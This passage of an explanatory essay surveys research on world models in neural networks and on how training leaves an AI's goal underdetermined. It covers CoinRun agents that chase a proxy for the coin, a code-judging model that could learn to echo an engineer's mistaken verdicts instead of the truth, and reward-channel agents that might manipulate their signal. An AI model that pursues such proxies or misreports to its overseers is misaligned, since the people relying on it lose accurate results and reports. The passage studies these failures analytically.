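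This reply only partly defends the transformer design. Liu and colleagues chose a history of two positions because they already knew that Newton's physics needs no more. Every sun in their simulation had the same mass, so the force depended only on where the planet was. They also relied on probes, which show that a network encodes the force but not whether it would apply Newton's law to a new task, as Vafa and colleagues required.

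Newton's law of gravitation appears many times in the training data of large language models, but that may not be enough for them to apply it. Vafa and colleagues gave three models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at 10 of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. The masses don't change within one solar system, so the force was just a constant divided by the squared distance, yet most of the models' predictions for the other times were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and used models that are now old, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

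### Why an agent that adapts widely must have a model

Good prediction does not guarantee a world model, but good decisions across enough changes do, according to a theorem that Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove. They describe an environment as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, together with the probability of each variable given its direct causes. An agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. Its regret is the amount by which its expected score falls short of the best possible. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

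- The decision has no effect on the parts of the environment that determine the score. Carrying an umbrella, for example, doesn't change the weather.
- Some changes in the environment alter which decision is best.
- The agent keeps its regret below a fixed bound after every change of a certain kind, in which something sets or shifts a variable without regard to the others, and after every random mixture of such changes. Its decision rule may differ from one change to the next, as if it knew which had occurred.
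- Whoever extracts the model knows how the agent's decisions are scored.

For almost every environment that meets these conditions, an observer can work out from the agent's decisions alone the causal links among the variables that influence the score, and the probabilities involved. The reconstruction is exact if the agent's regret is zero. If the regret is small, the errors in the probabilities are at most roughly proportional to it, and weak causal links may go undetected.

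The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. In a much simpler case than the one in the proof, an agent scores 1 for carrying an umbrella in the rain or leaving it at home on a dry day, and 0 otherwise. Rain has a natural probability p, which the observer doesn't know. An experimenter who controls the weather makes the day dry with probability q and otherwise leaves it alone, so the chance of rain becomes (1 − q)p. The agent should stop carrying the umbrella when this falls below one half. If it stops at q = 0.375, the observer can work out that p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 without the agent reporting it. If the agent's regret could be as high as 0.05, p would be between 0.76 and 0.84.

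An agent's behavior can similarly show whether it has learned what causes what. A low barometer reading goes with rain, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain. An agent that has learned only that the two go together will carry an umbrella after someone pushes the needle down, and its regret will be high. To keep its regret low both when the weather changes and when someone moves the needle, an agent must respond differently to the two changes, and an observer can detect that difference.

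*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings. It assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. The agent receives a goal as part of its input. If it keeps its regret low over a large set of simple goals, its choices reveal approximately how likely each action is to lead to each next state.

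The extraction works by, in effect, offering the agent bets. Suppose a button opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: the door opens at most k times in 100 presses, or it opens more than k times. Each option requires a different first move, which reveals the agent's choice. A competent agent picks the more likely outcome, so the value of k at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability. With a single press, the choice would show only whether the probability was above or below one half. Goals that involve more presses give a more precise estimate, so agents that can achieve more complex goals must contain more accurate models.

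The theorems support Pearl and Darwiche's view that adapting to change requires a model of how things work. They also imply that if a trained network adapts this widely, it has such a model, even if no one built one in. They do not show that training produces such networks, and the orbital network evidently was not one. Richens and Everitt point out that data on how often two variables occur together generally do not show which one causes the other, so a network that only observes may lack the information it would need to learn such a model.

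A sceptic can also question the word "contain". The proofs show that a model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but they do not identify any structure that the agent consults. An enormous table listing the right decision for every possible change would also satisfy the theorem. The 2024 theorem assumes a fixed list of variables, so it does not cover the new kinds of thing that Landgrebe and Barry Smith expect languages and economies to produce. Neither theorem requires the goal to be a good one, so an agent can have an accurate model and still pursue the wrong goal, like the courier who knew the whole town but left parcels at the old house.

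### Where the meaning might come from

Neither the probes nor the theorems explain why an internal state is about one thing rather than another. Othello-GPT's activations match an Othello board, but they would match any other game with the same structure just as well. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the difficulty with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. A computer that manipulates symbols according to their shapes is in the same position, and any meaning its symbols have seems to come from the people who read them.

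Harnad proposed that a machine's symbols could have meaning if a basic set were connected to an ability to recognise things from the senses, and the other symbols were built from that set. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He thought neural networks were a natural way to learn the basic categories. But a camera gives a computer more numbers, so his proposal still needs an explanation of why those numbers are about horses.

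The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, and that intention usually concerns something outside language. They conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from training on text alone, because text contains the expressions without the intentions.

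In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. This works for everyday chat. When A describes a new coconut catapult and how to build one, the octopus can send general praise, since B has often praised A's ideas. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are and has nothing useful to send.

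The octopus fails partly because it has read so little. If the cable had also carried thousands of books about bears, sticks and self-defence, the octopus might send advice that saved A's life. Bender and Koller could reply that it still wouldn't know what a bear is. They may be right, but then not understanding meaning would no longer predict failure in a new situation, and the critics' argument depends on that prediction.

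Another reply to the argument is that text contains more than form. What people write depends partly on what happens around them, so patterns in text carry information about the world. Othello-GPT, trained only on lists of moves, recovered the state of a board it had never been shown. Bender and Koller can fairly answer here too that the moves in Othello determine the board completely, while no amount of chat determines everything about the two islands. Their argument also applies only to training on text alone, so it leaves open what a model can learn from images or from people's judgements of its answers.

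Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use those judgements in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). They accept that Harnad's question about symbols also arises for vectors, the lists of numbers that neural networks compute with. They answer it with teleosemantics, a theory of meaning that the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, among others, developed for living things. According to this theory, what a state represents depends on its function, which in turn depends on its history.

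According to teleosemantics, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system has the state because carrying that information was useful in the past. A heart's function is likewise to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is why animals have hearts today. A frog has cells that respond to small, dark, moving things, and its ancestors survived because such things were usually flies. When the cells respond to a lead pellet, the frog snaps at it and gets no food. Teleosemantics counts this as a misrepresentation because the cells have not done what they were there to do, so the theory allows for error without a human interpreter. In Freeborn's version of the theory, the relevant role may be one for which the state was selected, learned or trained.

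Mollo and Millière argue that training can supply such a history. Training a network to predict text mainly gives its states the function of helping to predict text. But developers also fine-tune language models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters tend to prefer true answers. Fine-tuning then preserves some states because they track facts, which gives those states the function of tracking facts. In this view, a language model's states can be about the world even if it has no camera or body. Adding a camera would not be enough by itself, since the resulting vectors would also need a function.

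The hardest problem for this reply is saying exactly what training selected for. Philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's cells represent flies, food or small dark moving things, since these nearly always coincided in the frog's past. Raters reward answers they believe, so a model's states might have the function of tracking the raters' beliefs rather than the facts. Defenders can point out that raters sometimes check, and that tracking their beliefs is useful partly because many of those beliefs are true. So some states plausibly have the function of tracking facts, but this does not identify which ones.

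One can also reject the idea that history fixes meaning. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce the exact parameters of a trained model. The two models would behave identically in every situation, yet teleosemantics implies that only the trained one represents anything. Some philosophers think this kind of case refutes the theory, and others accept the consequence. Either way, the case bears on the critics' prediction, because if two models can differ in grounding and still behave identically, grounding of this kind cannot by itself determine whether a model handles a new situation well. It can only determine whether a bad output counts as a mistake about the world. Having the right history would not satisfy Brian Cantwell Smith's later, stronger demand that a system be committed to the world.

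### Understanding in fragments

Freeborn leaves open which theory of meaning is right and sets out a modest standard of understanding. By this standard, a system understands some property of a target if it contains an adequate model of part of the target, stable links connect the model to the target, and the system can use the model to predict reliably without having memorised the answers. A link might be a camera that turns light into pixels or a rule that assigns a token to each square of a board. The links must be fixed before the system is used and operate automatically, so a person cannot supply them afterwards by interpreting the output. Therefore, if anything understands, it is often the whole working program rather than the network alone.

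Networks can meet this standard. One of Freeborn's examples is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113, so that 110 + 5 gives 2. He trained it on 60 per cent of the possible pairs. It soon got nearly all of those right but did badly on the rest, which suggests that it had memorised the training pairs. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent. By then its outputs had a regular structure that depended on the sum of the two numbers, as one would expect if it had found a single rule.

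Freeborn thinks such unity is unusual. His "fractured understanding hypothesis" holds that networks typically capture real regularities in many pieces, each reliable in its own area, rather than in a few general principles. Flexible networks can easily represent such a patchwork, and training tends to find it first because gradient descent proceeds by small local improvements. Once the errors are low, there is little pressure to reorganise. In the addition example, a penalty on large parameters supplied that pressure, and a simple rule existed for the network to find. Without both, Freeborn expects the fragments to remain. He cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of partial tricks. The different force laws that Vafa and colleagues found in different samples fit the same pattern.

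This leads to a different prediction about new situations from the critics'. A network should cope with some changes and fail at others that look no larger to a person. Its behaviour may shift abruptly when a small change moves the input from one of the network's linear pieces to another. It should also fail when a cue that was reliable in the training data no longer is, and it may have trouble with familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, because it hasn't represented them separately.

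The hypothesis also matters for testing. Freeborn borrows the philosopher Ioannis Votsis's idea of a "monstrous" theory, a bundle of claims in which evidence for one does not support the others. With Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, evidence from falling cannonballs also supports predictions about planets. If a network's knowledge is monstrous, its success on one kind of problem is little evidence of how it will do on the next.

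Almost any uneven record of success and failure would fit the hypothesis, so to test it properly, researchers would have to locate the fragments in advance, perhaps with probes, and predict where the network will fail. Fragmentation also does not clearly distinguish machines from people. A physicist can catch a ball without using Newton's equations, but Freeborn expects that the same physicist would probably miss it on the Moon.

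Freeborn developed the account for networks in general and leaves large language models for later work. He treats whether these models understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world as separate questions. Applying the hypothesis to words such as "cruelty" or "consent" therefore goes beyond his evidence. If it does hold for such words, a model could apply one correctly in thousands of ordinary cases and still misapply it in an unfamiliar case that most people would find easy.

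## Why training data leave the intended goal open

A system's training examples may fit several goals equally well, as the courier's deliveries did before the customer moved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why more deliveries of the same kind would not have helped tell those goals apart.

### Two goals that fit the same levels

Imagine an observer who watches a skilled player of a simple video game and tries to work out the player's goal. Each level begins at the left, and a coin lies at the far right. The observer considers two goals, "reach the coin" and "go right", and thinks at the outset that "go right" is three times as likely. The odds on the coin are therefore 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent. After each level, the observer multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

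likelihood ratio = P(actions, if the goal is the coin) / P(actions, if the goal is to go right)

Suppose the player goes the way its goal requires in 95 per cent of levels and blunders in the rest. Both goals require running right, so the ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, when the player runs right, and 0.05/0.05, also 1, when it blunders. Each level therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and after 100,000 such levels the probability that the player's goal is the coin is still 25 per cent.

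Now someone puts the coin to the left of the starting point, and the player runs left and takes it. A player who wants the coin would do this 95 per cent of the time, while a player who wants to go right would do it only by mistake, 5 per cent of the time. The ratio is 19, so the odds that the player wants the coin become 19 to 3, a probability of 86 per cent. The same result on a second level of this kind raises the probability above 99 per cent.

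A network and its training method favour some functions over others that fit the data equally well, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. This bias serves the same purpose as the observer's initial odds, although gradient descent does not keep a list of goals with a probability for each. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that far more functions fit a finite set of examples than are correct, so the function that training produces depends heavily on this bias.

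### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a real version of the coin game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and the training procedure strengthens those that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which required getting past enemies and obstacles. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. A computer generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

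The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was specified correctly, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. The problem was the choice of training levels, in which the agent never had to distinguish the coin from its location.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference may reflect only the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

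When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the tests, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

This remedy sometimes requires a larger change to the training data. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then trained others with the cheese placed anywhere within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, presumably because heading for the corner still finds the cheese quickly when the cheese is never far from it.

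Designers also have to notice an ambiguity before they can remove it. Instead of seeking the coin, the agent might have learned to go right or to head for the end wall. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so the two had learned different substitutes for the coin.

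Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to detect or provide more frequent feedback. In one of their mazes, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was a good strategy. In tests with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had favoured neither colour nor shape, so the choice came from the agent's inductive bias, and it isn't obvious that a person would call that choice wrong.

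An agent that misses the coin may also be merely incompetent. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes. One adds up, over all the goals the agent might have, the probability of the goal times the probability that an agent with that goal would take this path:

P_agent(path) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The other, P_device(path), is the same sum over fixed rules of behaviour that serve no goal. If the reward is low but P_agent is higher than P_device, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal. The researchers tested this on a small grid. For a program that went to the goal's old position, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing some goal. For a program that had memorised one route and moved at random when started anywhere else, the figure was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger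 environments, where researchers have to rely on experiments such as the permeable wall.

### A theorem about ambiguous training

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general result about such cases. It compares the developers' goal with some alternative and makes three assumptions:

- In every training situation, exactly the same behaviour is best for both goals.
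- In at least one other situation, whatever is best for the alternative is very bad for the developers' goal.
- As far as the developers know, the training method may produce any agent that behaves as well as possible in training.

Training may therefore produce an agent that pursues the alternative goal in the new situation. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that pursues the alternative goal perfectly in every situation. Because both goals require the same behaviour in training, this agent also behaves perfectly there, so the training method may produce it. An accurate model of the world does not prevent this, since the hypothetical agent has one.

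The proof is short, so its assumption about the training method matters most. Real training methods have inductive biases, and in CoinRun the bias clearly favoured running right. Another method might favour the intended goal just as strongly, so the theorem doesn't make misgeneralisation inevitable or even probable. It means that developers cannot tell from perfect behaviour in ambiguous training alone that an agent has the goal they intended. They would also need to know something about the method's bias, test the agent in a situation where the goals lead to different behaviour, or find the goal by examining the network's internals.

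Friedl and colleagues, who are mainly interested in honesty, consider a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer is always right during training, the goals "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" earn the same reward. They require different answers when the code has a bug too subtle for the engineer to spot. The same doubt about raters applied to Mollo and Millière's account of meaning. If the engineer instead makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, then, under some further conditions, every agent that earns the highest possible reward must copy those mistakes.

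### Values and mistakes in human behaviour

Developers could instead have a system work out what people want by watching them. In this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, the system looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that would explain a person's choices. But people make mistakes, so the system has to decide which of their choices reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the system cannot determine this from behaviour, even if it favours simple explanations.

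"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function R, which represents values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. If π is the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then p(R) = π. A system that observes π has to recover both p and R, but for any R, some p produces π from it.

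A man who loses at chess to his daughter every Sunday may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at it. In CoinRun, moving the coin once could distinguish two possible goals. But watching more of the man's games would not reveal which goal he has, because each explanation includes a planner, a way of turning goals into moves, that produces exactly the moves he would make in any position.

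Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations do very well by this measure:

- The father values nothing, and his planner produces these moves whatever his values are.
- In every position he values the move he actually makes, and he chooses perfectly.
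- In every position he values avoiding the move he actually makes, and he always chooses what he likes least.

Each of these programs needs a description of his behaviour and a few extra lines. Any planner and reward function that explain his behaviour can also generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than these programs, and the absurd explanations are among the simplest.

A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about as simple. Let −p be the planner that does, given any values, what p would do given the reverse of those values, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so reversing both the planner and the values leaves the behaviour unchanged. A machine that inferred that the father wanted to lose could predict all his moves and then, in trying to help him, make him play worse.

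*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a related blog post, compares the problem to choosing between physical theories that always make the same predictions. The theories' relative probability never changes, but this doesn't matter in practice because either can be used to make predictions. It does matter for values, because a machine that serves a person will act on the values it has inferred.

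Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a planner, take little code. They also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about reversed values does not depend on this conjecture.

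Yet people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They argue that observation alone cannot supply these "normative assumptions". Speech is also behaviour, so if the father says he wants to win, his statement is evidence of his wishes only on the assumption that people usually mean what they say. With that modest assumption, most observers would conclude that he wants to win. The argument rules out learning values from behaviour with no assumption except simplicity, but it allows learning them with a few reasonable ones.

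A language model could learn many of these assumptions from its training text. People in novels, advice columns and court judgments often call some choices mistakes and not others, and a model would predict such text badly if it could not tell these choices apart. A model that learned to do this would know what people assume, but its own goals might not follow those assumptions.

### Outcomes nobody has judged

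Even a correct reading of someone's behaviour reveals only their preferences about things they have had occasion to react to. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) notes that he would strongly prefer not to have a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one. He calls the difficulty of inferring such preferences the value generalisation problem. Statistics can sometimes solve it, as when Spotify uses what similar listeners play to predict whether someone will like an unfamiliar band, but no such record exists for a new technology or an unprecedented disaster. The problem also grows with a system's power, since a system that can affect almost everything needs to know far more about what people value than one that only picks the next song.

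De Font-Reaulx's solution is to infer values from other values. People want many things because they expect them to lead to something they care about more basically. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference that o makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of some further outcome x. Suppose that a woman called Miriam rates having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0. She believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Her expected value is −4 with the vaccine and −10 without it, so being vaccinated is worth 6 to her even if she gets nothing else from it. A system that knew how she felt about flu and what she believed about vaccines could work this out without ever having seen her near a clinic.

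A system that records only what people choose misses their reasons for choosing it. In *How Can AI Systems Understand Human Values?* (Creighton, 2019), the researcher Kaj Sotala describes a driver who always takes the longer route to save money, but would not do so while having a heart attack. A system that relied only on past journeys would still recommend the long route. A system that knew why the driver had chosen that route, and what else the driver cared about, could recognize that the reason no longer applied.

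De Font-Reaulx thinks that people's aversion to catastrophes, even unheard-of ones, should be easy to infer in this way, because a catastrophe would destroy so much that they already value. That seems right, and it suggests that the strangest situations are not always the hardest to judge. But the method has to start from basic values, and we can infer Miriam's from her flu shot only if we assume that she is acting sensibly. The method also gives no clear answer when two basic values conflict in a new situation and nobody knows their relative strength. De Font-Reaulx also does not settle what a system should do for a person who enjoys smoking only because he wrongly believes it is harmless.

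### A deep value tied to a surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models generalise from a person's choices when the evidence is ambiguous. In one illustrative example, a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and all these doctors happen to practise family medicine. A digital assistant recommending a new doctor could look for a good explainer or for another family doctor.

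The benchmark deliberately creates such coincidences. Its deep values are 11 moral duties and social values, such as justice, tradition and avoiding harm. Its surface features are matters of taste, such as formal or informal language. Each test has two stages.

1. The model reads 5, 20 or 40 of a user's past choices between two AI assistants. The user might always choose one that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally.
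2. The researchers swap the surface features. The model must predict whether the user would now choose an assistant that avoids harm and speaks informally, or one that promotes justice and speaks formally.

Guessing between the two options would follow the deep value half the time. Across nine models and more than 100,000 answers, the models followed it 30 per cent of the time, and every model scored below 50 per cent. Larger models did no better. In five comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the smaller one scored higher in three, and smaller models had a slight advantage when all the answers were combined. Scores depended more on which value was tested than on model size. Models followed tradition 51 per cent of the time, but followed most of the other values much less often.

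The models predicted the value-based choice 31 per cent of the time after five examples and 30 per cent of the time after 20 or 40, as the coin calculation predicts. The value and the surface feature went together in every example, so each example had a likelihood ratio of 1, and 35 more could not favour either explanation. The models' answers were not strictly errors, because the past choices did not show whether the user cared about harm or about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. The rate of 30 per cent measures the models' inductive bias, which favoured the surface feature.

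The study doesn't show how people would answer the same questions. The researchers asked people to predict a user's choices, but told them which value the user preferred. These people picked the option with that value 91 per cent of the time. Language models also did well when told which values the options embodied, so they could apply a named value but had difficulty inferring it from the choices. The newest of the nine models dates from April 2025, and the main test allowed no written reasoning, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

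### What more thought can add

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. With this reflection, the rate at which they followed the deep value fell to 25 per cent. The models often mentioned the surface features in their reasoning, which may have given those features more weight. A direct instruction to go by the deep value raised the rate only to 33 per cent.

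Better reasoning would not have removed the ambiguity either, because the evidence fits both goals equally well. The observer of the coin game could think about the 100,000 levels for a year and would still have odds of 1 to 3. A person who had never heard of coins or video games, and who saw only CoinRun's training levels, would be in the same position. The agent's failure is therefore poor evidence for the critics' view that machines go wrong in new situations because they cannot reflect.

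Most people playing the game for the first time would go for the coin, because they know from other games what coins are for. They might start with odds of 50 to 1 that the coin is the goal. The training levels would leave those odds unchanged too, so they would still expect the coin to matter after somebody moved it. The CoinRun agent had no such background. A language model has read a great deal about what people want, why they want it and what they regret, and this could settle many questions that its instructions and examples leave open.

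The benchmark suggests that models can also use such background knowledge poorly, since they knew enough to apply a named value but still tended to follow the surface feature. Reflection can help by bringing in relevant knowledge that the first answer ignored. If that knowledge doesn't resolve the ambiguity, a system that recognises it can look for new evidence. Inverse reward design, for instance, makes a system treat the reward its designers wrote as a clue to what they wanted, which gives it a reason to be cautious where that clue doesn't show what they wanted. The system would learn more from asking the designers one question about a coin on the left than from another 100,000 levels with the coin on the right.

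## What happens to a goal when a system's concepts change

A designer's answer about a coin is useful only while the system describes the world in terms of coins. Scientists have replaced their basic concepts many times. For example, chemists once explained fire by a substance called phlogiston and now explain it by oxygen. A system's ontology is the set of basic things and properties in its model of the world, and an ontological shift is a change in that set.

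In a well-known thought experiment in AI theory, a machine's goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Its engineers give it a model in which matter consists of atoms joined by bonds. They also give it a rule that scores outcomes by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, as they are in diamond. The machine can then compare any two plans by predicting the count each would produce.

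Later the machine adopts a better theory, in which the basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons. The scoring rule counts atoms, but the new model doesn't list any. If the machine applies the rule literally, every plan scores zero and it has no basis for choosing among them. If it goes back to the old model to score its plans, it will misjudge any plan that involves nuclear reactions, because elements never change in that model.

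An obvious repair is to count a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, as a carbon atom. Most of these nuclei have six neutrons, but a tiny fraction, called carbon-14, have eight and slowly decay into nitrogen. The old model had only one kind of carbon, so the rule doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts. An engineer who wanted hard drill bits might accept one, but a jeweller would not want to sell one because it is radioactive. If the machine then adopts quantum field theory, which treats particles as patterns in fields, it has to translate the rule again.

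Each new theory improves the machine's predictions, so the machine remains competent. But it could translate its goal badly into the new theory's terms and then efficiently make the wrong thing.

### Translating a goal into a new model

One way to avoid translating a goal into new concepts is to define it in terms of the machine's inputs, which stay the same when its model of the world changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. Human enjoyment of sugar is similar, in that the tongue reacts to sugar whatever a person believes about molecules, but it also reacts to saccharin. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, rejects the approach for a similar reason. Designers care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, so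 the agent may find ways to manipulate the signal.

De Blanc instead proposes a procedure for translating a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. His procedure works on models with a finite list of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives an observation. The model gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action, and the probability of each observation, given the state alone. The old and new models have different states but the same actions and observations, because the agent still has the same body.

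The procedure looks for two maps between the models. The first, φ, turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The second, φ⁻¹, turns each old state into a distribution over new states and need not exactly reverse the first. With φ in hand, the agent can work out the utility of any new state s by averaging over the old states t:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

Good maps let each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action would do, translate the result back, and get the same prediction as the new model gives directly. De Blanc measures any mismatch with a standard formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

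D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

P is the model's own prediction, and Q is the prediction that comes by way of the other model. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly. Let T_old and T_new be the tables of transition probabilities for a given action, and A_old and A_new the tables of observation probabilities. The procedure chooses the maps that minimise this sum, in which the terms with T are added up over all the actions:

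D(T_new ‖ φ⁻¹ T_old φ) + D(A_new ‖ A_old φ) + D(T_old ‖ φ T_new φ⁻¹) + D(A_old ‖ A_new φ⁻¹)

Each product reads right to left, so φ⁻¹ T_old φ means "translate into the old model, act, translate back". The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the table sizes incompatible. The version here follows the paper's written explanation instead.

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc used a program that started from random maps and repeatedly made small changes that reduced the sum. The program sometimes got stuck on poor solutions, so he took the best of ten runs. The table shows the map it found and the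 resulting values for his goal and, for comparison, a different one.

| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal had been old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The maps cannot be perfect. A step right from the middle of the five squares always leads to square 4, but predicting through the old model gives that outcome a probability of only 36 per cent. This mismatch adds −log 0.36 (about 1.02) to the sum. The procedure still has de Blanc's agent stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

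This goal was easy to translate because the agent can see when it is at the end. If the goal had been the third of the four squares, the middle square of the new corridor would have a value of about 0.5. That number comes from a probability, even though the agent can know exactly which square it is on. The old goal didn't define a value for such a square.

The same thing would happen with the diamonds. De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on how states behave and what the agent observes, so that the names of the states make no difference. Carbon-14 behaves more like the old model's carbon than like any other element in that model, so the procedure would probably count it as carbon. That may suit the engineer with the drill bits, but the procedure doesn't depend on why anyone wanted diamonds.

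De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and writes that it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover new sensors, time steps of a different length or quantities that vary continuously. He suggests that programmers could specify a family of possible models and do the translation for all of them before switching the agent on, but this helps only if the family includes the model the agent eventually adopts. The method is also hard to apply to most trained networks, because they have no separate table of utilities to translate.

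### When people's own concepts are wrong

In the corridor example, a programmer had already written the goal in terms of the old model. *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is about a machine that has to serve a person whose values concern things in the person's own model of the world. People care about trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, but their eyes register only light, and their brains infer the rest. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables.

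People also want these things to be real. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and would not be satisfied with a false report that she is. That person may never learn the truth or make a choice that depends on it, so a machine that watched their choices would learn nothing about the wish.

Wentworth describes a machine that tries to learn what people want by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. They rank the worlds with those reports low, so the machine may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. It could ask people to rank its possible actions instead, but then they would have to predict the consequences themselves, and some actions may involve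 concepts they don't have, as plans for genetic engineering would for a medieval farmer.

If the machine plans with the person's model of the world, it inherits that model's mistakes, but if it uses its own better model, the things the person values may not appear there. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. A more accurate model doesn't help the machine satisfy this wish, because the accurate model contains no ghosts.

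Trees are an easier case because, as Wentworth points out, they form a repeating pattern. Examining one tree tells you something about others, and even an alien with very different concepts could find that pattern useful. Diamonds also form a repeating pattern. Wentworth wants a method for telling when a human concept corresponds to something in the world, and what that thing is, but he does not give one in the post.

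Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, replied that nobody should impose a general rule from outside for matching old concepts to new ones. People have preferences about how to revise a value when its object turns out not to exist, and they have practice at doing so. A woman who leaves food for her grandparents' ghosts and then stops believing in ghosts might give up the custom, keep it as a way of remembering her grandparents, or spend more time with her living relatives. Demski wants the machine to learn which revisions people would endorse after thinking about them, which may differ from the ones they actually make.

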